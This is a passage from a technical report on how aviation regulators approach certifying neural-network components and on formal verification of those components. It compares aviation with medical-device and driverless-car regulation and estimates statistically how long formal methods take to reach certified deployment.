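The FAA began later, appointing a chief adviser on machine learning in June 2022 and starting to write its roadmap in May 2023 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The roadmap, published in 2024, contains principles but no detailed certification rules. The FAA prefers to work through real products one at a time and to record what it has agreed with each applicant in an issue paper, which identifies a new problem that existing guidance does not solve and sets out how that applicant may show compliance.

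Like EASA, the FAA will start with frozen networks, which it calls "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI that keeps changing in service. This restriction still excludes adaptive flight controllers like those NASA flew.

The FAA also wants evidence of a somewhat different kind. In meetings with industry it has listed six properties of a trained model for which applicants should write requirements:

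- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error in use;
- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, or how far the output moves when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs.

This list arguably leaves more room for proof than a set of process objectives does. For a network *f*, sensitivity asks for a number *L* such that

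|*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *L* for every valid input *x* and every change *δ* up to a given size.

Solvers for neural networks can prove this kind of statement, while tests can only show that nobody has found a violation yet. The FAA would presumably still accept tests for a low-risk function, but it has not said at what level of risk they would stop being enough.

AIA, the American manufacturers' trade association, argues that machine learning should not face stricter safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. This is a reasonable position on how safe a system must be, but it is less helpful on evidence, because the same level of safety may be much harder to demonstrate when nobody can trace a requirement into the design.

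The FAA is paying for research on the harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical three-camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. It assumes the system belongs at level A and builds a safety argument from three "overarching properties": intent (the requirements capture what people need), correctness (the product meets them) and innocuity (anything else the product does is harmless). The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for another means of compliance. The study is not FAA policy, and the researchers say the approach needs further work.

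### ED-324 is still a draft

The two authorities hope to agree on a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American engineering body SAE International calls ARP6983. The two standards bodies formed their joint committee in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By then a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Further documents, with use cases and supporting information, were planned for mid-2027.

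The first issue will cover networks trained on labelled examples and then frozen, for use up to level C in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control. It keeps the existing standards for systems, software and hardware and adds a layer between them for the learned component. A second issue is meant to add reinforcement learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

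Even publishing the standard may not settle how regulators approve learned components. The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses on the development process instead of on evaluating the finished model. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking.

In 2023 Cofer proposed different limits on which networks could be approved. For level D, testing against the requirements would be enough, as for any other software, with some added information about the data and the network. Networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be approved up to level A if the applicant completed the full learning assurance process and justified the absence of unintended behaviour. The justification could be a formal proof, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Only large networks, such as those that process images, would have to wait.

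Proof would have had a clear role under that scheme. The draft standard excludes the learned components that most need a proof and covers only those that can probably do without one. This choice is cautious and easy to defend, but it removes much of the commercial incentive to develop proof tools for certification.

### The cruise-altitude network

Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network further through the FAA's process than any other company on record. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins trained a compact network to give similar answers with less.

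The company picked the function because little depends on it. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and a bad suggestion mostly wastes fuel, so the function is at level D. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the aim was to "test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took over a year.

Collins began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

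1. the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
2. where the training data came from, how engineers selected them, and which tools and settings they used for training;
3. test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The FAA did not relax the requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger piece of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, say the case shows that existing processes can be used to certify machine learning.

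The issue paper is an agreement about the means of compliance, and a product still has to use it. No approved product with the network is evident, and neither Ford's remarks in October 2025 nor the paper by Bezzecchi and colleagues names one. The agreement is still valuable because it gives other applicants with a simple level D network some idea of what the FAA will accept. The listed evidence does not include a formal proof.

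### What proofs about aviation networks have shown

Collins has also worked on proofs, first with EASA in a joint study, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. The study used a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error would not affect the controls of an aircraft in flight.

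Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) describe the technical work in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They turned requirements into constraints for a solver. A stability requirement, for instance, limits how much the estimated life may change when a sensor reading changes slightly, and a monotonicity requirement ensures that the estimate moves in the right direction when signs of wear increase. They could not efficiently check these properties over all possible inputs, so they checked them in a small neighbourhood around each point in the test data. They combined abstract interpretation with simulations that search for a counterexample.

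Such neighbourhoods cover very little. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and engineers prove a property within 0.01 of each of 1,000 test points. The boxes around those points fill at most

1,000 × 0.02²⁰ ≈ 10⁻³¹

of the input space. Most of the remainder can never occur, because real inputs depend on one another, but nobody has proved anything about the part that can. Kirov and colleagues leave a bound on this approximation to future work.

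EASA concluded that formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several key objectives in its concept paper, but that the tools do not yet scale well enough. Collins, its partner, had an interest in a favourable conclusion, since the project positioned the company as a "tech leader in the area", according to Cofer's slides. The admission about scale did not serve that interest, and it agrees with the experience on ACAS Xu networks.

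Deciding which inputs can occur is difficult. If the training data contain altitudes from 0 to 40,000 feet and temperatures from −60 to 40 °C, allowing every combination may lead a solver to report a failure at 40,000 feet and 40 °C. That result is useless because the air is never that warm at that altitude. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* (Liu) proposes using the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. The hull reflects how temperature varies with altitude, and existing solvers can handle it directly because its sides are flat. However, a rare but real combination missing from the data may fall outside the hull, and then the proof does not cover it.

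For small networks, Collins has a stronger method. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, bounds a network's error over its whole input space. In a simplified version, suppose the best altitude always falls as the aircraft gets heavier, and the reference algorithm gives 37,000 feet at 60 tonnes and 36,600 feet at 62. For any weight in between, the right answer lies between those two. An abstract interpretation tool then shows that the network's output stays between 36,500 and 37,150 feet over the same range. The worst possible error is

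37,150 − 36,600 = 550 feet.

If the limit is 500 feet, the check fails. The engineers then run the reference algorithm at 61 tonnes, which gives 36,800 feet, and check each half separately. Between 60 and 61 tonnes, the right answer lies between 36,800 and 37,000 feet. If the tool shows that the network stays between 36,750 and 37,100 feet there, the error is at most 300 feet and that half passes. The engineers keep splitting the regions that fail until every region passes or they find a real error.

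Unlike a statistical bound, the result covers every point in the domain and has no confidence level. It does require some knowledge of how the true function behaves between data points, in this example that altitude falls with weight. The number of regions also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Clavière verified a network for an avionics function this way. It may well have been the cruise-altitude network, but the description of the work does not identify the network or indicate that the FAA relied on the result.

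Dense testing is a serious alternative for networks this small. Four inputs with 100 steps each give 100 million combinations, which a computer evaluating a million per second can test in under two minutes. If the aircraft's system also rounds every input to the nearest step, the test covers every input the network can receive. Such an exhaustive analysis would count as a formal method, although an applicant might simply call it testing.

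Proof tools can be useful without earning certification credit. Cofer reports an analysis that used Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to check a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. But the solver found cases in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

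### Daedalean and the first approvals

Daedalean, a Zürich company founded in 2016, chose a harder problem than Collins. Its system uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, from gliders to helicopters, and warn the pilot of a light aircraft. The company completed two joint projects with EASA. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) relayed an announcement that the projects had examined every step of learning assurance, "opening the door" to the first certification of an application that assists a human.

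The first certification has seemed close ever since. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected it by early 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first applications might be a runway-overrun warning system and then traffic detection, both within 12 months. In August 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that the company was aiming for the end of that year.

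| Source | Announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AVweb, May 2021 | The way is open for a first approval; no date | None evident more than five years later |
| Warwick, undated | Daedalean's traffic detection by early 2025 | Still uncertified in August 2025 |
| Dubois, undated | Runway overrun alerts, then traffic detection, within 12 months | No approval evident |
| Bezzecchi and colleagues, 2025 | EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025 | No approval evident |
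| Scerri, August 2025 | Daedalean's first certified product by the end of 2025 | No approval evident |

In September, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still listed Daedalean's PilotEye among the products that companies are bringing to light aircraft. That month, EASA told other authorities that applicants were exploring AI to assist aircrew. Its list of recent milestones included guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certificate. EASA had waited six years for a first approval, so it would very likely have mentioned one.

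Daedalean may have had less reason to hurry, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the system failed a test. Destinus, a European company with a large defence business, agreed to buy Daedalean in 2025, and Gouverneur described military customers who need no civil certificate as an active market.

Gouverneur says that Daedalean trains its network on flights over different kinds of landscape, checks it on separate data and then locks it. A proof could not replace much of this, because the natural specification is "report every aircraft in the picture", and nobody can define an aircraft in terms of pixels. A solver could perhaps prove that small changes in brightness do not hide one particular glider in one particular image. Researchers call this "certified robustness", but it gives little assurance that the network would detect a different glider.

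Other companies hope to contain this problem with the system around the network. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation told the panel Evans attended that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Other hardware and software must detect a failure in them, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. This is runtime assurance again, and when it is used for perception, an independent monitor may also miss the obstacle.

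### Medical devices

Regulators have approved far more learned components in medicine than in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which grew from 950 entries in August 2024 to about 1,250 in July 2025. If it has kept growing at about that pace, it now has more than 1,500. About three quarters of the devices work with medical images.

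More than nine in ten of these devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, the manufacturer would typically freeze the software, run it on a few hundred stored scans from several hospitals not involved in its training, and compare the results with specialists' judgement. It would also submit a risk analysis, a description of the software, security information and records of ordinary software tests. For some products, doctors also read the same cases with and without the software's help. Trials that follow new patients are much less common.

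Suppose 150 of the scans show a bleed and the software finds 141 of them, or 94%. With 95% confidence, its true detection rate is between about 89% and 97%, provided the scans resemble those it will process in use. That may be enough for a tool that moves urgent scans up a doctor's list, but it is far weaker evidence than would be needed to establish a rate of one failure in ten million hours.

The FDA has accepted similar figures where no doctor interprets the image. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. It missed about one case in eight, but many people with diabetes never have the recommended eye examination, so the realistic alternative was often no examination.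 The Air Force could make the same argument for Auto GCAS, but a manufacturer using a network to replace a working part of an airliner could not.

Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can also describe future updates and the tests for them in its original application, and then make those updates without applying again. Aviation has no settled equivalent. Under EASA's guidance, even a change to the computer that runs the network requires a new analysis of which objectives it affects. Durand would like a similar way to update networks in aircraft without repeating the whole certification.

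The FDA does not require a proof about the network for ordinary clearance of a device. This is because the specification for most of these devices is agreement with expert doctors, which can only be measured by comparing the device's output with the doctors' judgments on real cases.

### Automated cars

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car's driving software before the car goes on the road. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly concern features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate problems and order recalls afterwards. States decide who may operate a car without a driver.

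California has one of the more demanding systems for self-driving cars. A company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to move from testing to public use. It must define where and when the cars can drive, and certify that they obey traffic law and will not operate outside those conditions. It must also summarise its testing, including collisions, and show that it can pay damages of up to $5 million. The state's Public Utilities Commission issues a separate permit to carry paying passengers. Much of this evidence is the company's own statements, and the department does not examine the neural networks in nearly as much detail as DO-178C requires for ordinary code.

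California relies heavily on being able to withdraw permission. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Pulling over was the car's fallback manoeuvre, meant to be safe when something has gone wrong. A proof that the car always pulls over after a collision would have held in this case but would not have prevented the dragging.

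European authorities approve vehicles before they are sold. In December 2021 Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation 157, at first for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The regulation prescribes driving tests and requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis and development process. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles takes the same approach and also requires reporting once the vehicles are in service. Neither regulation requires a formal proof. A manufacturer can include a theorem such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in its safety analysis, but the authority may accept a different analysis from another manufacturer.

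Companies gather most of the statistical evidence about driverless cars after they receive a permit. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. Waymo had driven only a few million miles without anyone at the wheel when it received its California permit in 2023. It passed 100 million in 2025 and publishes comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Injuries are common enough to measure this way, so the safety case for the cars is much stronger now than when California issued the permit.

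Regulators of cars and medical devices can accept modest evidence at first because one failure usually harms few people, they can compare the product with humans whose error rate is known, and they can stop its use quickly. These conditions mostly don't hold for airliners. Conventional airliner software already has an excellent record, which a neural network has to match before it enters service. A formal proof would be more useful for airliners than for cars or medical devices, but aviation authorities have so far kept learned components out of the functions where a proof would help most.

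### Entries in the record

Medical devices, driverless cars, Daedalean's system and the cruise-altitude network are products whose approvals or applications do not appear to rest on formal methods, so the count excludes them.

The EASA and Collins study applied the same kind of method as Reluplex to an industrial network and real bearing data, so the existing entry for proofs about a network's outputs moves from stage 2 to stage 3, though that placement is doubtful. The bound on a network's error over its whole input space gets a separate entry because it is a different property. Both entries remain censored cases.

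| Method | First published | First certified deployment | Lag in years | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of properties of a network's outputs (revised entry) | 2010 | None evident | 16 and still open | 3?, tried on an industrial network |
| Bound on a network's error over its whole input space | 2025 or earlier | None evident | 1 or more and still open | 3?, tried on an avionics function |
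| Cruise-altitude network | Not applicable | None evident | Not applicable | Means of compliance agreed, outside the count |
| Traffic detection from camera images (Daedalean) | Not applicable | None evident | Not applicable | Seeking approval when last reported, outside the count |
| AI-enabled medical devices | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | In routine use, but outside the count |
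| Driverless cars | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | In commercial service, but outside the count |

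## Calculating how often methods arrive and how long they take

Eight of the 23 methods in the record have reached certified deployment. Seven concern conventional software or hardware, one concerns a safety monitor, and none concerns a learned or adaptive controller. The shares and lags below are this report's own calculations and use simple arithmetic.

### The combined record

The table covers every method counted in the earlier sections. "Conventional" means people wrote the behaviour down or computed it in advance, so this group includes the ACAS X table. "Learned" covers neural networks and controllers that adapt in flight. Darlington's shutdown computers are in the monitor group because they act only when something goes wrong in the reactor.

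| Method | Group | First published | Furthest stage | Outcome by December 2026 | Lag, or age if unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B method for software | Conventional | 1988? | 5 | Deployed 1998 | 10? |
| Design proof of a security policy (A1) | Conventional | 1973 | 4 | Deployed 1985? | 12? |
| Model checking of interlockings | Conventional | 1990 | 5 | Deployed 2010? | 20? |
| Proof of separation between compartments | Conventional | 1981 | 4 | Deployed 2005 | 24 |
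| Unit proof | Conventional | 1969 | 5 | Deployed 2006 | 37? |
| Verified compiler | Conventional | 1967 | 4 | Deployed 2017? | 50? |
| Checking of configuration data with B | Conventional | ? | 5 | Deployed, date unknown | ? |
| Proof that a table's advisories avoid collisions | Conventional | 2015 or earlier | 3? | Unfinished | 11 |
| Proof that a processor implements its instruction set | Conventional | 1983? | 3 | Unfinished | 43 |
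| Proof of a kernel's code | Conventional | 1979? | 3 | Unfinished | 47 |
| Proof of no run-time errors (Astrée) | Conventional | 1977 | 3 | Unfinished | 49 |
| Comparison of requirement and program tables | Monitor | 1980? | 4 | Deployed 1990? | 10? |
| Checking of learned certificates during operation | Monitor | 2025 | 2 | Unfinished | 1 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Monitor | 2017 | 3 | Unfinished | 9 |
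| Barrier-function filter | Monitor | 2014? | 3 | Unfinished | 12 |
| Simplex with a proved backup | Monitor | 1996? | 3? | Unfinished | 30 |
| Bound on a network's error over all inputs | Learned | 2025 or earlier | 3? | Unfinished | 1 |
| Proof that a corrected network matches its table | Learned | 2021 | 2 | Unfinished | 5 |
| Closed-loop proof about a network that steers | Learned | 2019 or earlier | 2 | Unfinished | 7 |
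| Proof of properties of a network's outputs | Learned | 2010 | 3? | Unfinished | 16 |
| L1 adaptive control | Learned | 2006? | 3 | Unfinished | 20 |
| Neural-network adaptive control | Learned | 1992? | 3 | Unfinished | 34 |
| Adaptive control with a Lyapunov proof | Learned | 1980 or earlier | 3 | Unfinished | 46 |

The simplest summary is the share of methods in each group that were deployed, together with the median lag of the deployed methods with known dates.

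| Group | Methods | Deployed | Share | Median lag of deployed methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11 | 7 | 64% | 22 years (six dated cases) |
| Monitor | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 years (one case) |
| Learned | 7 | 0 | 0% | None |
| All | 23 | 8 | 35% | 20 years (seven dated cases) |

These shares are imprecise because the groups are small. If each group were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 31% to 89% for conventional methods and from 0.5% to 72% for monitors.

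The 64% covers only methods that engineers in industry had already applied to real software or hardware, because every conventional method in the table has reached at least stage 3. A newly published method has a much smaller chance of reaching certified deployment.

### Why unfinished cases have to stay in

The median of 22 years is too short because it leaves out every method that has not yet reached certified deployment. Three conventional methods have gone 43, 47 and 49 years without reaching it. If an authority relied on all three tomorrow, their lags would be among the longest in the table. Counting such methods as failures would also be wrong, since the proof about the ACAS X table is only 11 years old and just one conventional method is known to have reached certified deployment in less time.

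Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They count each patient only for the time that patient was observed. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues explain how to do this when a second outcome can prevent the first, in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (2004). For example, a woman who dies in a road accident can no longer die of breast cancer. Similarly, a method that everyone has abandoned will not earn certification credit, although abandonment, unlike death, can be reversed.

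For methods, the cumulative incidence of deployment, which is the estimated share deployed within *t* years of publication, is

*C*(*t*) = Σ (*d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ) × *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁).

The sum covers every lag *t*ⱼ up to *t* at which a deployment happened. *d*ⱼ is the number of methods deployed at that lag, and *n*ⱼ is the number still under observation just before it. *S*(*t*ⱼ₋₁) is the estimated share of methods that had been neither deployed nor abandoned up to that point.

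Ten conventional methods have usable dates. At 10 years, one of the ten, the B method, is deployed, so the share deployed is 1/10 × 100% = 10%, and 90% remain undeployed. Observation of the ACAS X proof ends at 11 years, which leaves eight methods under observation. At 12 years, one of these eight, the A1 design proof, is deployed, which adds 1/8 × 90% = 11.25% to the share deployed. The later shares are calculated in the same way.

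| Years since publication | Method deployed | Still under observation | Estimated share deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B method | 10 | 10% |
| 12 | A1 design proof | 8 | 21% |
| 20 | Model checking of interlockings | 7 | 33% |
| 24 | Separation proof | 6 | 44% |
| 37 | Unit proof | 5 | 55% |
| 50 | Verified compiler | 1 | 100% |

Including the unfinished methods raises the median lag from 22 years to 37, the point where the estimate passes one half. The last row is an artefact because only one method was still under observation at that age, and it happened to succeed. The earlier rows are also uncertain, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points for the 20-year figure.

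The record contains no abandoned methods, so the second outcome has played no part yet. It would if the count treated the end of a well-known product as the end of its method. Proofs of whole processors would then be abandoned in about 1991, when the VIPER business collapsed, eight years after they began. The first steps become:

1. At 8 years, one of ten methods is abandoned. That is 10%, and 90% remain.
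2. At 10 years, the B method is one of nine, which adds 1/9 × 90% = 10% to the share deployed. 80% remain.
3. At 12 years, the A1 design proof is one of seven, which adds 1/7 × 80% = 11.4%.

After 12 years, an estimated 21.4% of methods are deployed, 10% are abandoned and 68.6% are still open. After 37 years, the figures are 56%, 10% and 34%. Treating the abandoned method as unfinished would raise the 37-year deployment estimate from 56% to 62%, because that calculation assumes the method still had the same chance of deployment as the others. *Loss to Follow-Up as a Competing Risk in an Observational Study*, a paper on HIV infection, notes that this shortcut always overestimates whenever there are competing outcomes.

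### What zero out of seven supports

For learned controllers the observed share is 0%, which nobody should take as the true probability. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. After *k* successes in *n* trials, it puts the probability of success in the next trial at

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With no successes in seven trials, that is 1/9, or 11%.

Laplace's rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the count, so with no data it gives 50%. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that examined the rule for forecasts of advanced AI, considers that starting point implausibly high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends choosing a lower one based on comparable cases or common sense. Starting with one imagined success and 15 imagined failures gives about 6%, which falls to 1/23, or about 4%, after seven real failures. With only seven cases, the estimate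 depends mostly on the starting assumption.

An upper confidence bound avoids that assumption. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If *n* cases produce no events, the upper limit at confidence 1 − *α* is

1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

If none of seven methods has reached certified deployment, the 95% upper confidence bound on the arrival rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 35%. The shortcut 3/*n*, which works well for thousands of test flights, would give 43%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples of more than 30.

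The record is therefore compatible with a success rate of one in three for learned controllers. Even that bound is too tight, because it counts a method published last year as a failure. Only three of the seven methods are at least 20 years old, and none of them was deployed within 20 years, so the upper bound on the share deployed in that time is 63%. Lowering the bound below 10% would require following 29 methods for 20 years without a single deployment.

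Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* similarly warns that the rule of succession does worst when success normally takes a long time and the observation period has been short. Proofs about neural networks that no longer learn fit that description well.

It is more informative to ask how surprising the zero would be if learned controllers followed the same timetable as conventional software. According to the table of cumulative shares, a conventional method is still undeployed with probability 45% at age 46, 56% at 34, 67.5% at 20 and 79% at 16. The three youngest methods had no real chance yet. Multiplying these gives

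0.45 × 0.5625 × 0.675 × 0.7875 ≈ 0.13.

On that timetable, we would expect about 1.5 deployments by now, but there would still be a 13% chance of none. The true chance is probably higher, because the adaptive controllers' failures to reach deployment are not independent: they share customers, aircraft and regulators.

Counting years instead of methods gives a similar result. The ten conventional methods produced six deployments in 303 years of waiting, or about 2 per 100 years. The monitors produced one in 62 years. The learned group produced none in 129 years, which is long enough to use the 3/n shortcut, and 3/129 gives an upper limit of 2.3 per 100 years. That limit is slightly above the conventional rate, so the lower rate for learned controllers could still be due to chance. There are good technical reasons to expect certification to be harder for them, and the argument has to rest mostly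 on those reasons rather than on these rates.

### Famous cases are famous because they succeeded

The way methods got into the record is a more serious problem than the small numbers. Line 14 has an entry because it worked and people kept writing about it. Somebody may have proposed an equally clever way of verifying train software in 1988 and dropped it after two papers, and nobody would think of including it today. The record contains no abandoned methods, which is suspicious because some of 23 real research programmes should have been abandoned.

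Most published surveys share this bias. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) reports data on 62 industrial projects, collected through an open invitation, mailing lists and personal contacts. People who had worked on the projects answered for 56 of them. Of the respondents, 95% agreed that using formal methods had been successful, 5% had mixed opinions and none disagreed. If one project in ten had failed and engineers on failed projects had been as willing to reply as the others, the chance of 56 replies without a failure would be about 0.3%.

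The survey team expected people who saw no value in formal methods to be under-represented, and Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues say in *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods* that the review "is not a statistical survey". The survey still limits the numerator. Certification standards applied to 30% of the projects, or about 19, so no more than about 19 could have been certified deployments. Bicarregui and colleagues also found very few published reports of a second use, although 75% of respondents said they would use similar methods again. In the combined record, four of the eight deployed methods reached routine use, a share that may be too high because of the same selection bias.

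More recent surveys do not try to draw a sample. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues state that they selected the applications in *Formal Methods in Industry* according to their own expertise and experience. That is reasonable in a paper arguing that universities should teach the subject, but the selection cannot serve as a denominator for calculating how often methods reach certified deployment.

Searching such surveys for more cases would make the bias worse. The 2009 survey describes Mondex, an electronic cash card from National Westminster Bank and the software house Platform Seven. In 1999 it became the first product certified at level E6 of ITSEC, a European security standard. E6 is roughly equivalent to EAL7 and required a formal proof that the design obeyed the security policy, including that no card could create money. The 200-page proof was written by hand and revealed a flaw in a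 minor protocol. Mondex clearly counts as a certified deployment, and so do the two Airbus analyses of running time and memory use that earned credit under DO-178B. None of the three is in the record. Adding them would raise the conventional share from 7 of 11 to 10 of 14, or 71%, without providing any new information about failures.

We can roughly correct for missing failures by supposing that the record includes every success but only one in five of the conventional methods that engineers tried without success. The four unfinished entries then represent 20, and the share is 7/27, or 26%. If the record includes only one in ten, the share is 7/47, or 15%. Nobody knows the right fraction, but even one in five would be good for a search that starts from well-known cases.

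### Counts that start from papers

Mapping studies come closer to a fair denominator because researchers search databases with fixed terms and classify everything relevant, including work that was never deployed. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021) started with 4,346 search results on railway signalling, the most successful area for formal methods, and kept 328 papers.

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
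|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 17 | 5% |
| Industrial problem studied in a laboratory | 222 | 68% |
| Between laboratory and validation by railway experts | 16 | 5% |
| Validation by railway experts | 51 | 16% |
| Between validation and product development | 4 | 1% |
| Development of a railway product | 18 | 5% |

Between 18 and 22 papers, or 5% to 7%, document the development of a real product. The combined record would have to include only about one in 27 of the unsuccessful methods for its conventional share to fall to 6%.

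Counting papers, however, is different from counting methods. Ten academic papers may refine one technique, and a company may use that technique for 20 years without publishing anything. The review counts 79 papers as industrial, and between 23% and 28% of those document a product. This share is a better comparison for the record's conventional methods, which had also all reached industry. It is close to the 26% from the rough correction, though partly by luck.

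The trend is ambiguous. The number of papers rose from 17 to 33 a year in 2016, while industrial studies declined after peaking in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have lost interest, or they may have stopped writing about methods that had become ordinary. The review raises the second possibility but cannot test it with research papers alone. Model checking of interlockings is now routine, which suggests that the second possibility is at least part of the explanation.

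For learned components, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) narrowed 13,464 search results to 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020, mostly on methods relevant to transport. Only 14 (6%) proposed a direct way to certify a system by making it comply with a safety standard. The others each addressed a single difficulty, such as robustness to small changes in an image, outside any particular certification project. Companies took part in 40% of the papers, so a lack of industrial interest does not explain the low share.

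The two figures of about 6% measure different things. The railway papers describe products that engineers developed, whereas the 14 machine-learning papers describe proposals. The review found that terms related to certification became common in this literature only after 2017. Even if these proposals took only about ten years to reach certified deployment, as the B method did, most would not get there before 2027.

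### Redwine and Riddle's 17 years

Other software technologies have also been slow to spread. In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published a study of how long software technologies took to get from the first clear idea to the point where they could spread through the profession. It took 17 years on average, 11 in the best case and 23 in the worst, according to Pfleeger (1998) in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*. A working technology took 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

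The six dated conventional methods in the combined record took 25.5 years on average, 50% longer than Redwine and Riddle's average. The real gap may be larger, because Redwine and Riddle counted the years until a technology was ready for general use, while the record counts only to the first certified product. But much of the gap comes from the start dates. Measuring the lags for unit proof and the compiler from the first published tool instead of the earliest publication lowers the average for the six to 14 years, slightly less than Redwine and Riddle's.

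Their average probably has the same flaw as the simple median of 22 years. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) lists where each of their 14 technologies stood in 1985. Six, including Unix and structured programming, had become popular. Formal verification was among the eight that had not, although people outside the original research groups were using it. If the average covers only the six that had become popular, it is too short.

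Pfleeger also criticises the study's loose definition of a technology, which put an operating system and an Air Force regulation on the same scale. The combined record is somewhat better, but it still counts a proof about a whole kernel and a check of track data as one method each. Redwine and Riddle thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others, and that caution fully applies to a sample of ten.

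### How far the answer moves

Changing one choice at a time shows which of them matter.

| Choice | Main count | With the other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start the lag at the first working tool, where its date is known | Median 37 years | Median 20 years |
| Accept the SACEM train control system (1989) as the first certified unit proof | Median 37 years | Median 24 years |
| Require routine use instead of one certified product | 8 of 23 methods | 4 of 23 methods |
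| Accept regular use without certification credit | 8 of 23 methods | 12 of 23 methods |
| Count broad techniques instead of methods | 8 of 23 methods | 4 of 4 techniques |
| Count railway papers instead of methods | 8 of 23 methods | 18 to 22 of 328 papers |

Both medians include the unfinished conventional methods. The first row changes four start dates, to 1999 for unit proof, 2006 for the compiler, 2001 for Astrée and 2009 for the kernel proof. The second row changes only one doubtful entry, but this moves the median by 13 years, so the 37 should be quoted only with its conditions.

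If regular use counts as success, the successes also include Astrée, seL4, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the adaptive controller in Boeing's guided bombs. The controller is the only success in the learned group. All four broad techniques (theorem proving, model checking, abstract interpretation and constraint solving) have contributed to a certified product, if solver-based checks of interlockings count. Accurate numbers could therefore support both a researcher's claim that formal methods have a perfect record and a critic's claim that 95% of the work never reaches a product.

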